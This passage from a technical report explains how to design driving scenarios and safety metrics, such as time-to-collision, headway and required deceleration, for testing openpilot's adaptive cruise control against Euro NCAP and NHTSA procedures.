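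The difficulty of S4 depends on when and how hard the lead vehicle brakes, and the paper's text gives neither. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 11 m. If the ego vehicle has already slowed to a steady 30 mph, 25 m behind, it needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it is still doing 50 mph and is 60 m behind, it needs 3.5 m/s², which is openpilot's limit. At 50 mph and 40 m behind, it needs 4.9 m/s² and will crash. All three runs fit the description of S4. Repeating the scenario therefore requires the researchers' published code, and anyone designing a similar one should include the trigger in the specification, for example "the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² when the gap first falls to 40 m".

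S5 has the same problem, since the text gives no distance, speed or duration for the cut-in. S6 is gentler than its description may suggest, because the vehicle that comes into view is also travelling at 30 mph and the ego vehicle gains space when the nearer car leaves.

None of the six scenarios, S1 to S6, begins with a stationary vehicle in the lane. Some of the crashes that NHTSA is investigating involved one, so these scenarios cannot show how openpilot would have handled those crashes.

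### Lead vehicles that are stopped, slower or braking

openpilot's own planner tests do include stationary cars. Qodo's *Testing Longitudinal Control Behaviors in OpenPilot*, a page from a software-testing company, reproduces the code. In its hardest stopping case the ego vehicle does 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a lead vehicle 120 m ahead. The lead vehicle starts at 30 m/s and drops to zero within a second, so the gap is about 110 m once it is stationary and the required deceleration is 2.8 m/s². Another case starts at 20 m/s and 90 m, and needs 2.5 m/s².

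In three cases, the ego vehicle starts 35 m behind a lead vehicle, both at 20 m/s, and the lead vehicle then brakes to a stop at 1, 2 or 3 m/s². If the planner responds at once, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 0.9, 1.5 or 2.0 m/s² to avoid a collision, because it can use both the 35 m gap and the distance the lead vehicle covers while stopping.

Some cases imitate late detection, which is more interesting for a camera-based system. In one, a stationary car is 120 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner receives no data about it for two seconds. By then 80 m remain, and the ego vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A delay of 3.2 seconds would leave 56 m and require braking slightly above openpilot's limit. A tester can increase the delay in small steps to find the longest tolerable one, then compare that with how late the real network detects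 stopped cars. Another case is labelled "3+ m/s²", although its lead vehicle brakes at 2.95 m/s². It is harder than the others because the planner first receives data about the lead vehicle when that vehicle starts to brake.

Outside testers have published tougher tests. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates new cars for safety, and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) includes a set for ACC. Euro NCAP (2025) describes the 2026 changes as its largest revision since 2009, so a test plan copied from an older paper may contain outdated values. The current values for a car as the target are:

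| Test | Ego vehicle | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, straight road | 60–130 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Stationary, curved road | 60–130 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Slower | 60–130 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Slower | 70–130 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Braking | 55 km/h | 50 km/h, then brakes at 4 m/s² |
| Cut-in, ends at TTC 0 s | 50 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Cut-in, ends at TTC 1.5 s | 120 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Cut-out, 3 s before the stopped car | 70 km/h | Lead vehicle at 50 km/h |
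| Cut-out, 3 s before the stopped car | 90 km/h | Lead vehicle at 70 km/h |

Speeds go up in steps of 10 km/h, which makes 36 runs. If the carmaker predicts its results, the laboratory checks a sample of them; otherwise, it runs every speed. Nobody supplies predictions for a car with openpilot added, so an independent tester should plan for all 36 runs.

Euro NCAP counts only ACC braking of up to 5 m/s², because it wants to measure the cruise control and not the emergency brakes. openpilot brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it has to start earlier than the protocol allows for. To stop for a stationary car, it needs 40 m at 60 km/h and 186 m at 130 km/h, plus the distance it travels before the brakes respond. Testing at increasing speeds therefore shows how far ahead openpilot can detect a stationary car. If it avoids the target at 90 km/h but hits it at 100 km/h while braking at its limit,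 it started to brake roughly 90 to 110 m away.

The slower targets are also harder than S1. A car at 130 km/h closes on a target at 20 km/h more than three times as fast as the ego vehicle closes on its lead in S1. Since braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference, openpilot needs 133 m to match the target's speed, compared with 11 m in S1.

Two Euro NCAP protocols include a braking target, but they set the gap to it differently. In the ACC test, the gap is whatever the car keeps on its closest following setting. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which tests emergency braking and warnings, fixes the time headway (the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed) at 1 second. Both cars drive at the same speed, from 30 to 130 km/h, before the target brakes at 4 m/s².

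A fixed headway looks like a fair way to keep the difficulty the same at every speed, but it doesn't. If both cars drive at speed *v* with headway *h*, the lead vehicle brakes at *a*₁ and the ego vehicle can brake at a smaller *a*₂, then the ego vehicle avoids a collision only if its delay is shorter than

*h* − (*v*/2)(1/*a*₂ − 1/*a*₁).

With *a*₁ = 4 m/s² and openpilot's *a*₂ = 3.5 m/s², the longest tolerable delay is 0.75 seconds at 50 km/h and 0.36 seconds at 130 km/h. On a Volkswagen ID.4, comma.ai measured braking delays of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds for a gentle command, which are already longer than the 0.36 seconds allowed at 130 km/h. The real margin is slightly larger because the target takes up to a second to build up its braking, but openpilot will probably need the factory AEB in the faster versions of this test.

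Slow traffic needs its own scenario. NHTSA's *Traffic Jam Assist System Confirmation Test* (2019) is a working draft for research into Level 2 and Level 3 systems at 15 and 25 mph. In its car-following test, the lead vehicle brakes to a stop at 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²) and waits until the ego vehicle has been stationary for at least three seconds. The lead vehicle then accelerates gently back to its original speed and brakes to a stop at 0.5 g. If openpilot cannot restart the car by itself, the tester needs to end the test after the first stop.

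The following-distance setting can matter more than any of these speeds. NHTSA uses the longest setting and Euro NCAP uses the shortest. At 25 mph, increasing the gap from one second to two adds 11 m, about 60% of the 18 m that openpilot needs to stop from that speed. Results from different settings are not comparable, so a report that omits the setting is hard to use.

The type of target matters too. Euro NCAP repeats most of its ACC tests with a motorcycle positioned off-centre. In one version the motorcycle stands 1 m behind a stationary car, so a system that detects only the car will plan to stop too late. Scenarios S1 to S6 include no comparable test.

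### Cut-ins

*ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a test of production driver assistance in heavy traffic by the American motoring organisation AAA, recommends that carmakers improve cut-in response and lane centering. Cut-in results depend heavily on the numerical values chosen for the scenario.

openpilot's planner test has the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and a car at 15 m/s that appears 50 m ahead. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the TTC is 10 seconds and the required deceleration is 5²/(2 × 50) = 0.25 m/s². Many drivers would just lift off the accelerator. It is a reasonable check that the planner responds to a second vehicle at all, but it says almost nothing about dangerous cut-ins.

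In Euro NCAP's motorway cut-in, the ego vehicle drives at 120 km/h and the other car at 70 km/h, a difference of 13.9 m/s. When the other car finishes its lane change, the TTC is 1.5 seconds and the gap is 20.8 m. If the ego vehicle started braking only then, it would have to decelerate at 13.9²/(2 × 20.8) = 4.6 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than openpilot can command and eighteen times the figure in the planner test.

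openpilot can still pass if it reacts during the lane change. The other car takes about 3.1 seconds to cross into the lane, and when it starts the gap is about 64 m, which needs only 1.5 m/s². For openpilot's 3.5 m/s² to be enough, the brakes have to be fully on about half a second before the lane change ends. With a braking delay of 1 second, openpilot has to decide about 1.5 seconds before the end, when the other car is halfway across the line. comma.ai's own list of limitations mentions vehicles that are only partly in the lane, so this scenario goes straight at a known weakness.

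Euro NCAP's low-speed cut-in is designed to require an early reaction. The ego vehicle drives at 50 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, and the TTC is zero when the lane change ends, so the ego vehicle will hit the other car by then if it doesn't brake. The lane change takes a little more than 5 seconds, so openpilot needs to brake at only about 1.1 m/s² if it starts at the beginning. It has to be at full braking no later than 1.6 seconds before the end, when the other car has only just fully entered the lane.

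NHTSA tests a cut-in whose danger TTC does not show. The other car travels at the same speed as the ego vehicle, 15 or 25 mph, and moves in from 7.5 m ahead. The gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. Within 0.1 seconds of completing the lane change, the other car starts braking to a stop at 0.3 g or 0.5 g. At 25 mph and 0.5 g, an ego vehicle that has not opened the gap needs at least 3.1 m/s² of braking and can delay it by only about 0.2 seconds. In another version, the other car starts 10.7 m ahead and brakes at 0.1 g during the lane change.

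| Cut-in | Speeds (ego / other) | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's planner test | 20 / 15 m/s | 50 m | 10 s | 0.25 m/s² |
| Euro NCAP, motorway | 120 / 70 km/h | 20.8 m at the end of the lane change | 1.5 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| Euro NCAP, low speed | 50 / 10 km/h | About 58 m at the start of the lane change | About 5 s | 1.1 m/s² |
| NHTSA, then braking at 0.5 g | 25 / 25 mph | 7.5 m | Infinite until it brakes | 3.1 m/s² |

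A specification for a cut-in should fix at least these parameters:

- **Gap**, and the instant at which it applies. Euro NCAP measures it at the end of the lane change and NHTSA at the start, so the same figure in metres means different things.
- **Speed difference.** Required deceleration grows with its square. To push the planner's 50 m cut-in up to openpilot's limit, a tester would have to raise the difference from 5 to about 19 m/s, or keep it at 5 m/s and shrink the gap to 3.6 m.
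- **Sideways speed.** The car in Euro NCAP's motorway test crosses at an average of 1.1 m/s and the one in the low-speed test at about 0.7 m/s. A slow crossing gives more warning but leaves the car straddling the line for longer.
- **Later braking**, with its strength and timing.
- **The ego vehicle's following setting**, which decides how much room there is for the other car to move into.

Sampling all of these on a grid soon requires a lot of simulation. Four parameters with ten values each make 10,000 concrete scenarios, which at 100 seconds each is more than eleven days of simulated driving. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that a grid can also miss the most critical scenarios, because they may lie between its points.

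A tester can remove much of the grid before the first run by calculating the required deceleration for every combination, allowing for the measured braking delay, and dropping most cases below about 0.5 m/s² and most above about 5 m/s². The runs then concentrate between about 1.5 and 3.5 m/s², where the outcome depends on how early openpilot reacts. A few impossible cases should stay in, since they show whether the warning sounds and how much speed the car loses before impact. A few easy cases should stay too, because the calculation assumes ideal braking and openpilot may fail to detect the other car at all.

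On a test track, the other car never follows its planned motion exactly. NHTSA accepts a run only if the gap before the lane change is within 1 m of its target and the braking reaches its target, give or take 0.05 g, within half a second. Even within these tolerances, the required deceleration for the 25 mph cut-in with 0.5 g braking ranges from 2.8 to 3.5 m/s². Testers should therefore calculate it from the measured values of each run.

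NHTSA also has the other car start its lane change only after the ego vehicle has been within 1 mph of the lead vehicle's speed for at least three seconds. A simulation can easily copy this rule, and without it two runs of the same scenario may begin with the ego vehicle in different states.

### Vehicles revealed by a cut-out

A cut-out becomes dangerous when the lead vehicle has been hiding something much slower. In Euro NCAP's tests, the lead vehicle starts to change lanes 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. In the faster version, the ego vehicle has a set speed of 90 km/h and the lead vehicle travels at 70 km/h. If the ego vehicle has slowed to 70 km/h and follows one second behind a lead vehicle 5 m long, the stationary car is 83 m ahead when the lead vehicle starts to change lanes, and the ego vehicle can stop in time by braking at 2.3 m/s². But if the stationary car stays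 hidden until the lead vehicle is halfway across, only 53 m remain and the ego vehicle needs to brake at 3.6 m/s².

Once the lead vehicle has gone, an ACC that hasn't yet detected the stationary car will accelerate towards the set speed of 90 km/h. A tester who sets the cruise speed equal to the lead vehicle's speed prevents this acceleration and unintentionally makes the test easier.

In NHTSA's version, the lead vehicle starts to swerve out of the lane 12.2 m before the stationary car, or 1.1 seconds of travel at 25 mph. Its sideways acceleration is about 5 m/s², compared with 1.5 m/s² in Euro NCAP's test. How hard the ego vehicle must brake depends strongly on its following-distance setting. If the stationary car becomes visible one second after the swerve begins, an ego vehicle following two seconds behind must brake at 2.2 m/s² to stop in time, and one following one second behind must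 brake at 3.6 m/s².

NHTSA revised this procedure after trying it out. Rao and Forkenbrock (2019), in *Traffic Jam Assist Test Development Considerations*, ran the scenarios with a 2017 Mercedes E300, Tesla Model S and BMW 540i. The 2019 draft lengthened the distance at the reveal from 10.7 to 12.2 m, reduced the hardest braking in the other scenarios from 0.6 to 0.5 g, and dropped the 10 and 20 mph runs to reduce the workload. Fogle, Manahan and Forkenbrock later studied whether testers could add more vehicles to the reveal and cut-in tests. Adding vehicles is much simpler in a simulator, where they require no extra equipment and there are no foam cars to rebuild after a crash.

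### Curves

A car travelling at speed *v* on a curve of radius *R* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*. At 50 mph, *v*² is about 500 m²/s², so a 200 m curve needs 2.5 m/s². The first two radii in the table below come from the S-bend in Euro NCAP's steering test, which cars drive at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. The last column gives the distance at which a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane appears a full lane width (3.7 m) to one side of straight ahead.

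| Radius | Sideways acceleration at 50 mph | At 130 km/h | Lead vehicle appears one lane over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 m | 0.6 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | 76 m |
| 374 m | 1.3 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 53 m |
| 200 m | 2.5 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 38 m |

On the bend with a 374 m radius, a car reaches openpilot's steering limit of about 2.5 m/s² at roughly 110 km/h. openpilot should therefore have enough steering for the S-bend at 100 km/h but not at 130 km/h, unless it slows down beforehand, which Euro NCAP permits. A tester should look up the limit for the car and openpilot version before choosing speeds, because leaving the lane on a bend that needs more than the limit only confirms that the limit exists.

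How a bend begins matters as much as its radius. The curvature of Euro NCAP's tighter bend increases steadily over 26 m, then stays at its maximum for only 5 m. At 60 km/h the sideways acceleration builds up over 1.6 seconds. At 130 km/h it reaches a value nearly five times as high in 0.7 seconds, so it has to build up about ten times as fast. Cars with slow steering, like the Kia EV6 in comma.ai's steering check, can't do this quickly enough, even on bends where they can reach the peak acceleration. A simulated road that jumps from straight to curved in one step would be unrealistically harsh.

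Detecting a lead vehicle is harder on a curve because the system has to work out which lane that vehicle is in. A vehicle at distance *d* on a curve of radius *R* is about *d*²/2*R* to the side of the straight-ahead line. On a 200 m curve, a lead vehicle 60 m away is 9 m to the side, at an angle of about 9°. A system that underestimates the curvature will place the lead vehicle in another lane and may accelerate towards it, which comma.ai lists among openpilot's limitations. A system can also mistake a slower car in the neighbouring lane for a lead vehicle and brake unnecessarily.

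Euro NCAP tests part of this with a stationary car in the first bend of the S. The car stands in the middle of its lane, with a rear corner touching the line that the lane marking would follow if the road continued straight on. A system that looked only straight ahead would find it at the very edge of its path. For openpilot, a small set of runs on the same curve at the same speed would tell more:

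- an empty road, to measure lane keeping alone;
- a steady lead vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane;
- a lead vehicle that brakes in the curve;
- a slower vehicle in the neighbouring lane, with the ego vehicle's own lane empty.

Curve tests need a run with a vehicle in the neighbouring lane, for which the ego vehicle should not brake. Without that run, a system that brakes for everything on a curve would appear to perform very well. Each run also needs a mirrored version, because left-hand and right-hand curves put different traffic ahead of the car.

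When a car brakes in a curve, its tyres must provide both braking and steering force, and the combined acceleration is the square root of the sum of the squares. At openpilot's limits of 3.5 m/s² for braking and about 2.5 m/s² for steering, that is 4.3 m/s². NHTSA's test surface has a friction coefficient of at least 0.9, which allows 8.8 m/s², so a dry road has ample grip for both. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with friction lowered by up to 75%. Halving it from 0.9 would allow 4.4 m/s², barely enough for full braking and steering together. At a quarter of the dry value, no car could drive a curve with a 200 m radius at 50 mph.

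The specification should therefore state where the lead vehicle brakes. If the ego vehicle slows from 50 to 40 mph before the bend, its sideways acceleration falls by 36% and the tyres have more grip left for braking. If the lead vehicle brakes when both cars are in the bend, the ego vehicle may be at its fastest where its view ahead is shortest. The collisions in S4 occurred particularly in runs where the lead vehicle braked abruptly on a curve.

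### Steady cruising

Steady cruising is the control condition. The ego vehicle drives the same road at the same speed in the same light, with no event to respond to. Any departure from smooth driving then comes from openpilot, the car or the simulator, and the tester can see how much variation to expect in the other scenarios. For example, the planner's gentle cut-in needs only 0.25 m/s² of braking. If the car's acceleration fluctuates by that much on an empty road, a tester can't tell whether it reacted to the cut-in.

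Published tests give steady cruising little attention. openpilot's planner tests include one case, at 25 m/s, and it runs with the system disabled. Chen and colleagues did not test on an empty road, although S1 comes close. The ego vehicle starts 230 m behind the lead vehicle, drives for about 20 seconds with it far ahead, and then follows it. Because the lead vehicle's speed never changes, openpilot has no need to speed up and slow down repeatedly, so openpilot itself caused the swings in speed that the researchers saw in S1.

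A useful control set has one run on an empty road and one behind a lead vehicle at constant speed. The tester needs to decide when the car has settled, because the system makes corrections in the first seconds after engagement that will not recur. Euro NCAP's rule for measuring a car's steady speed works well here, averaging the speed over 20 seconds, beginning 10 seconds after the car first comes within 10 km/h of the set speed. Because an average hides oscillation, a cruising test should also record the highest and lowest speeds in the same window.

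In Experimental mode the set speed is only a ceiling, so the tester also has to check which speed the model chooses. comma.ai's speed convergence test does this on an empty simulated highway, from various starting speeds, including a standstill. Its release post, *openpilot 0.11*, describes the new model as much more confident than earlier ones but gives no target speed or tolerance.

An outside tester can use the same idea to take a measurement without deciding what speed is right. The tester starts the car at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s on the same stretch of road, with the set speed well above the traffic speed, and compares the speeds after 60 seconds. If the model settles on a speed regardless of where it started, all four runs will end at about the same speed. The spread between the final speeds measures how far the model falls short of this. The test is pointless in Chill mode, where the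 driver's set speed is the target.

Lane drift shows up only in long runs. A car that starts about 0.95 m from the lane line and drifts 1 cm per second takes about 95 seconds to reach the line. A 10-second scenario would record only 10 cm of movement, which looks like normal wandering.

Needless braking is harder to provoke, because an empty simulated road contains few of the things that cause it. Testers can add some, such as slow traffic in the next lane, parked cars on the hard shoulder, or the shadow of a bridge if the simulator can render one. Even so, a 100-second run at 50 mph covers only 2.2 km. If openpilot braked needlessly once every 100 km, a tester would need about 45 such runs, on average, to see it once. Testers can look for it more efficiently in recordings of real driving.

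## Measuring hazard: time-to-collision, following distance, braking and lane position

Most scenario runs end without a crash, so a tester needs numbers that separate a comfortable run from a near miss. All the usual metrics come from a few signals, which a simulator can log at every 10 ms step:

- the speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of each vehicle near it
- the gap from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the rear bumper of each vehicle ahead
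- the braking that openpilot requested and the deceleration that the car achieved
- the ego vehicle's sideways position and the width of the lane
- openpilot's own estimate of the lead vehicle's distance and speed

In the formulas below, *d* is the gap, *v* the ego vehicle's speed, *u* the lead vehicle's speed and *c* = *v* − *u* the closing speed. *y* is the distance from the ego vehicle's centre to the middle of the lane, and τ is a time-to-collision (TTC) limit that the tester chooses.

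| Metric | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | *d*/*c*, or infinite if the gap is not closing | s |
| Time headway | *d*/*v* | s |
| Following distance | *d*, once the ego vehicle has settled at the lead vehicle's speed | m |
| Required deceleration | *c*²/2*d*, if the lead vehicle holds its speed | m/s² |
| Hardest brake value | Strongest brake command in the run, as a share of full braking | % |
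| Jerk | Change in acceleration divided by the time it takes | m/s³ |
| Distance to the lane line | (lane width − car width)/2 − \|*y*\| | m |
| Time exposed TTC | Total time with TTC below τ | s |
| Time integrated TTC | τ − TTC, added up over the time spent below τ | s² |

### Where time-to-collision comes from

Crashes are rare at any one place, so traffic engineers have long counted near misses instead. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring them by time-to-collision (TTC), the time left before two vehicles collide. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong explain in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that Hayward assumed both vehicles would keep to their present course and plotted TTC against time. The curve fell until somebody took evasive action and then rose again. Its lowest point measured how close the vehicles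 had come to colliding, and testers still report this minimum TTC.

Swedish researchers measured TTC at the moment a road user started to brake or swerve. At an urban junction, they counted anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict and estimated about one crash per 100,000 such conflicts. At rural junctions, they found they also had to consider speed, and eventually graded severity by TTC divided by closing speed.

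Minimum TTCs are only comparable between runs with similar closing speeds, because the braking needed at a given TTC rises with closing speed. Since TTC is *d*/*c*, the required deceleration *c*²/2*d* equals *c*/(2 × TTC). At a TTC of 3 seconds, a car closing at 9 m/s needs 1.5 m/s² of braking, but one closing at 30 m/s needs 5 m/s², which is more than openpilot can command. TTC is still the most used measure of how critical a situation is, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

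### One approach by hand

Take scenario S1, in which the ego vehicle at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) closes on a lead vehicle at a steady 30 mph (13.4 m/s). At a gap of 60 m, TTC is 6.7 seconds, required deceleration is 0.67 m/s² and time headway is 60/22.4 = 2.7 seconds. If neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 8.94 m every second and the figures change as follows:

| Gap | TTC | Time headway | Required deceleration | Share of openpilot's 3.5 m/s² limit | Time left to start braking at the limit |
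|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 0.67 m/s² | 19% | 5.4 s |
| 30 m | 3.4 s | 1.3 s | 1.3 m/s² | 38% | 2.1 s |
| 15 m | 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 2.7 m/s² | 76% | 0.4 s |

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, calls the fifth column the brake threat number and the last one the time to brake. When the brake threat number reaches 100%, which happens at a gap of 11.4 m in this approach, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

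Required deceleration doesn't account for the time the brakes take to respond, as the last row shows. At 15 m, openpilot needs only about three quarters of its permitted braking, but it has 0.4 seconds to get the brakes fully on. The Volkswagen ID.4 in comma.ai's braking report took at least 0.6 seconds to reach even a gentle braking target. With a 0.6-second delay, the ego vehicle would hit the lead vehicle at a relative speed of about 3.5 m/s.

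An ACC should also end up at a sensible distance, and a car that only just avoids contact has not managed this. The review gives a stricter version, the deceleration to safety time, which is the braking needed to reach the lead vehicle's speed with a headway of *t* seconds to spare:

*c*²/(2(*d* − *u* × *t*)).

To keep a spare headway of 1 second, the ego vehicle must brake at 0.86 m/s² at 60 m and 2.4 m/s² at 30 m. At 15 m the formula gives 25 m/s², which no car can reach. Well before the plain required deceleration became worrying, a tester using this version would conclude that the car could not brake hard enough.

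### Situations that TTC misses

Two cars driving at 15 m/s with 3 m between them have an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero, because the gap is not closing. Only the headway, 0.2 seconds, shows the danger. If the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the ego vehicle does nothing, they collide after 1.4 seconds.

TTC also does not account for braking that has already begun. In the 30 m row above, if the lead vehicle has just started to brake at 3 m/s², TTC is still 3.4 seconds, but the cars would meet after 2.4 seconds if the ego vehicle held its speed. The review calls this shorter figure the potential time-to-collision.

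The lead vehicle's braking changes the required deceleration too. If the lead vehicle brakes at *a*, the ego vehicle needs *a* + *c*²/2*d*, provided that the two speeds match before the lead vehicle has stopped. If the lead vehicle stops first, the ego vehicle has the gap plus the lead vehicle's stopping distance to use, and needs

*v*²/(2(*d* + *u*²/2*a*)).

The second formula applies here and gives 4.2 m/s², compared with 1.3 m/s² behind a steady lead vehicle. A TTC of 3.4 seconds can therefore occur both in situations that openpilot handles easily and in ones it cannot handle.

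Headway has the opposite weakness, because it ignores closing speed. A car travelling at 50 mph, 30 m behind another vehicle, has a headway of 1.3 seconds whether the vehicle ahead is doing 50 mph or standing still.

On a curve, TTC is reliable only if the correct lead vehicle is chosen. If openpilot assigns the car ahead to the neighbouring lane, the TTC calculated from openpilot's own data jumps to infinity while the real gap keeps shrinking. comma.ai anticipated part of this problem. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, a version of the planner with both driving modes, includes a function that limits acceleration in bends so that the car does not speed up after losing its target.

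The function allows a car at 50 mph no acceleration on a 200 m curve. On a 374 m curve it allows up to 1.3 m/s², but the planner's general cap at that speed is already 0.9 m/s², so the function's limit has no effect. The function applies only in Chill mode, and its formula for sideways acceleration is incorrect, according to a comment in the code. A tester can therefore expect the car to behave differently on tight and gentle curves after it loses its lead vehicle.

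At a cut-in, the first TTC value in the log depends on the rule for when the other car becomes the lead vehicle. In Euro NCAP's motorway cut-in (120 km/h against 70 km/h), TTC is about 4.6 seconds when the other car starts its lane change, 3.1 seconds halfway through and 1.5 seconds at the end, if nobody brakes. TTC also jumps at a cut-out, from infinity behind a lead vehicle travelling at the same speed to about 4 seconds when a stationary car replaces it. Testers can avoid these problems by calculating TTC for every vehicle that overlaps any part of the ego vehicle's lane, keeping a separate curve for each, and taking the lowest value.

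The metrics often disagree, as such gaps would suggest. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) compared 33 metrics, in up to 51 variants, on recordings of ordinary motorway driving and of collisions and near misses. They converted each metric's output into risk classes and measured how far each pair of metrics agreed, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average agreement was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The comparison covered only straight roads, where the lead vehicle is easiest to identify.

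Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, conclude that metrics of this kind are mostly biased. In car-following tests that included openpilot, they instead searched for the combinations of gap and speeds from which the ego vehicle avoids a collision. This avoids arguments over which metric is right, but a developer cannot tell from these combinations whether a failure came from late detection or weak braking. TTC, headway and required deceleration are still useful for that purpose, as long as the tester reports them together.

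### Counting the time spent in danger

The minimum TTC describes only one instant. By that measure, a car that briefly dips to 2 seconds looks worse than one that stays at 2.5 seconds for a long time, although many drivers would find the second more alarming. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time spent below the limit τ. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below the limit the car was. In a log with 10 ms steps, TET is the number of steps below τ multiplied by 0.01 seconds, and TIT is the sum of τ − TTC over those steps, multiplied by 0.01 seconds.

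Three invented runs with a limit of 3 seconds show how the rankings differ:

| Run | Minimum TTC | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC dips to 2 s and recovers, all within half a second | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s² |
| TTC stays at 2.5 s for 4 s while the car brakes gradually | 2.5 s | 4 s | 2 s² |
| The car never brakes and hits the lead vehicle | 0 s | 3 s | 4.5 s² |

The second run is possible for openpilot. The ego vehicle could be 20 m behind and closing at 8 m/s, then slow so that the gap and closing speed shrink in proportion, ending 4 m behind and closing at 1.6 m/s. This run scores higher than the crash on TET, because without braking TTC falls by one second every second and the crash is over in three seconds. The crash scores higher on TIT, which the review also describes as the more accurate measure.

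TET and TIT are most useful when a car repeatedly approaches the vehicle ahead. In S1, for example, openpilot's speed kept rising and falling behind a steady lead vehicle. The minimum TTC reflects only the worst of those approaches, while TET and TIT increase with each one that takes TTC below the limit. Both also increase with the length of the run, so testers should divide them by duration when comparing runs of different lengths.

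### Reading a hard brake

A braking percentage is a command to a particular car or simulator. The deceleration it produces depends on the brakes, the car's weight and the road. On ice, a car braking at 100% may hardly slow down.

Chen and colleagues report the hardest brake value as a percentage, which isn't enough to work out the deceleration. The value for S4 was 86.7%. If full braking in their simulator meant 8 m/s², that would be 6.9 m/s², about twice what openpilot may request, so full braking would have to mean about 4 m/s². On that scale, the hardest brake value for S1, 32.7%, would be 1.3 m/s². But in an S1 run that they plotted, the car slowed from about 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 seconds, an average of 2.6 m/s². The plotted run may have been unusually harsh, or the simulated brakes may have been stronger than the commands assumed.

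A tester can avoid this by logging the car's actual deceleration. If only braking percentages are available, the tester can calibrate them by commanding 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% braking on a straight, level road and recording the deceleration each time. This has to be repeated for every friction setting in the test.

A hard brake, even when measured in m/s², can reflect either a late or a prompt reaction. Suppose openpilot brakes at 3.5 m/s² when the lead vehicle in the worked example is 15 m ahead. If that vehicle has been in plain view since 60 m, openpilot waited 5 seconds while the required deceleration rose from 0.67 to 2.7 m/s². If the vehicle has just cut in at 15 m, openpilot reacted at once and did well. Both runs have the same braking, the same gap when braking starts and the same minimum TTC, so the tester must also record the gap at which the hazard first appeared to tell them apart.

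| Hazard appears at | Braking starts at | Minimum TTC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | 1.4 s | Late detection or a late decision |
| 15 m | 15 m | 1.4 s | Prompt rescue |
| 60 m | 55 m | 6.2 s | Early but needlessly harsh |
| No hazard | Anywhere | Infinite | False braking |

TTC was 1.7 seconds when braking started and fell to a minimum of 1.4 seconds. When the lead vehicle holds its speed, TTC keeps falling until the ego vehicle brakes at more than *c*²/*d*, which is twice the deceleration required to avoid a collision. At 15 m that threshold is 5.3 m/s², so openpilot's 3.5 m/s² avoids the collision but cannot raise TTC immediately. At 55 m, 1.5 m/s² is enough to raise TTC as soon as braking starts.

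One workable definition of the onset of braking is the first moment when deceleration exceeds 0.5 m/s² and stays above that level for 0.2 seconds, which excludes most cases of easing off the accelerator. The Swedish researchers used the TTC at that moment. It depends less on how well the brakes work than the minimum TTC does, so it is a better measure of how early the system reacted.

Jerk measures how abruptly braking builds up. If deceleration rises from 0 to 3.5 m/s² in half a second, the average jerk is 7 m/s³. *Longitudinal Jerk (LongJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of criticality metrics, rates jerk as useful for analysing critical events afterwards but poor at detecting them live, since it appears only after somebody reacts. This makes jerk especially easy to misread when testing a system that might not react. If openpilot drives at a steady speed into a stopped car, jerk is zero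 until the impact, so a low figure is reassuring only if the other metrics show that nothing dangerous happened.

Noise also affects jerk the most, because calculating jerk from speed requires differentiating twice. If each speed reading is off by up to 0.01 m/s, the acceleration between two readings 10 ms apart can be wrong by 2 m/s², and the jerk by 400 m/s³. Testers therefore have to smooth the signal, but smoothing flattens real peaks. A half-second average reduces a 0.2-second burst of braking to 40% of its height. Jerk values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same smoothing.

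### How openpilot chooses its following distance

openpilot has no setting for following distance in metres or seconds. Instead it has a "driving personality", which comma.ai describes in *openpilot 0.9.7* as analogous to follow distance. Since that version, the following-distance button on the steering wheel switches between personalities. An accidental press therefore changes the test, and testers should log the setting.

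The planner turns the personality into a time *T*. In openpilot's source code for 0.9.7, *T* is 1.25 seconds for "aggressive", 1.45 for "standard" and 1.75 for "relaxed". The target gap in metres is

*T* × *v* + 6 + (*v*² − *u*²)/5.

The 6 m is the gap that remains when both cars have stopped. The last term assumes that both cars can brake comfortably at 2.5 m/s², and gives the ego vehicle extra room when it is faster. When the speeds are equal, the term is zero, so the desired gap is 6 m plus a distance that grows with speed.

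| Speed of both cars | Aggressive | Standard | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22.8 m (1.7 s) | 25.4 m (1.9 s) | 29.5 m (2.2 s) |
| 50 mph | 33.9 m (1.5 s) | 38.4 m (1.7 s) | 45.1 m (2.0 s) |
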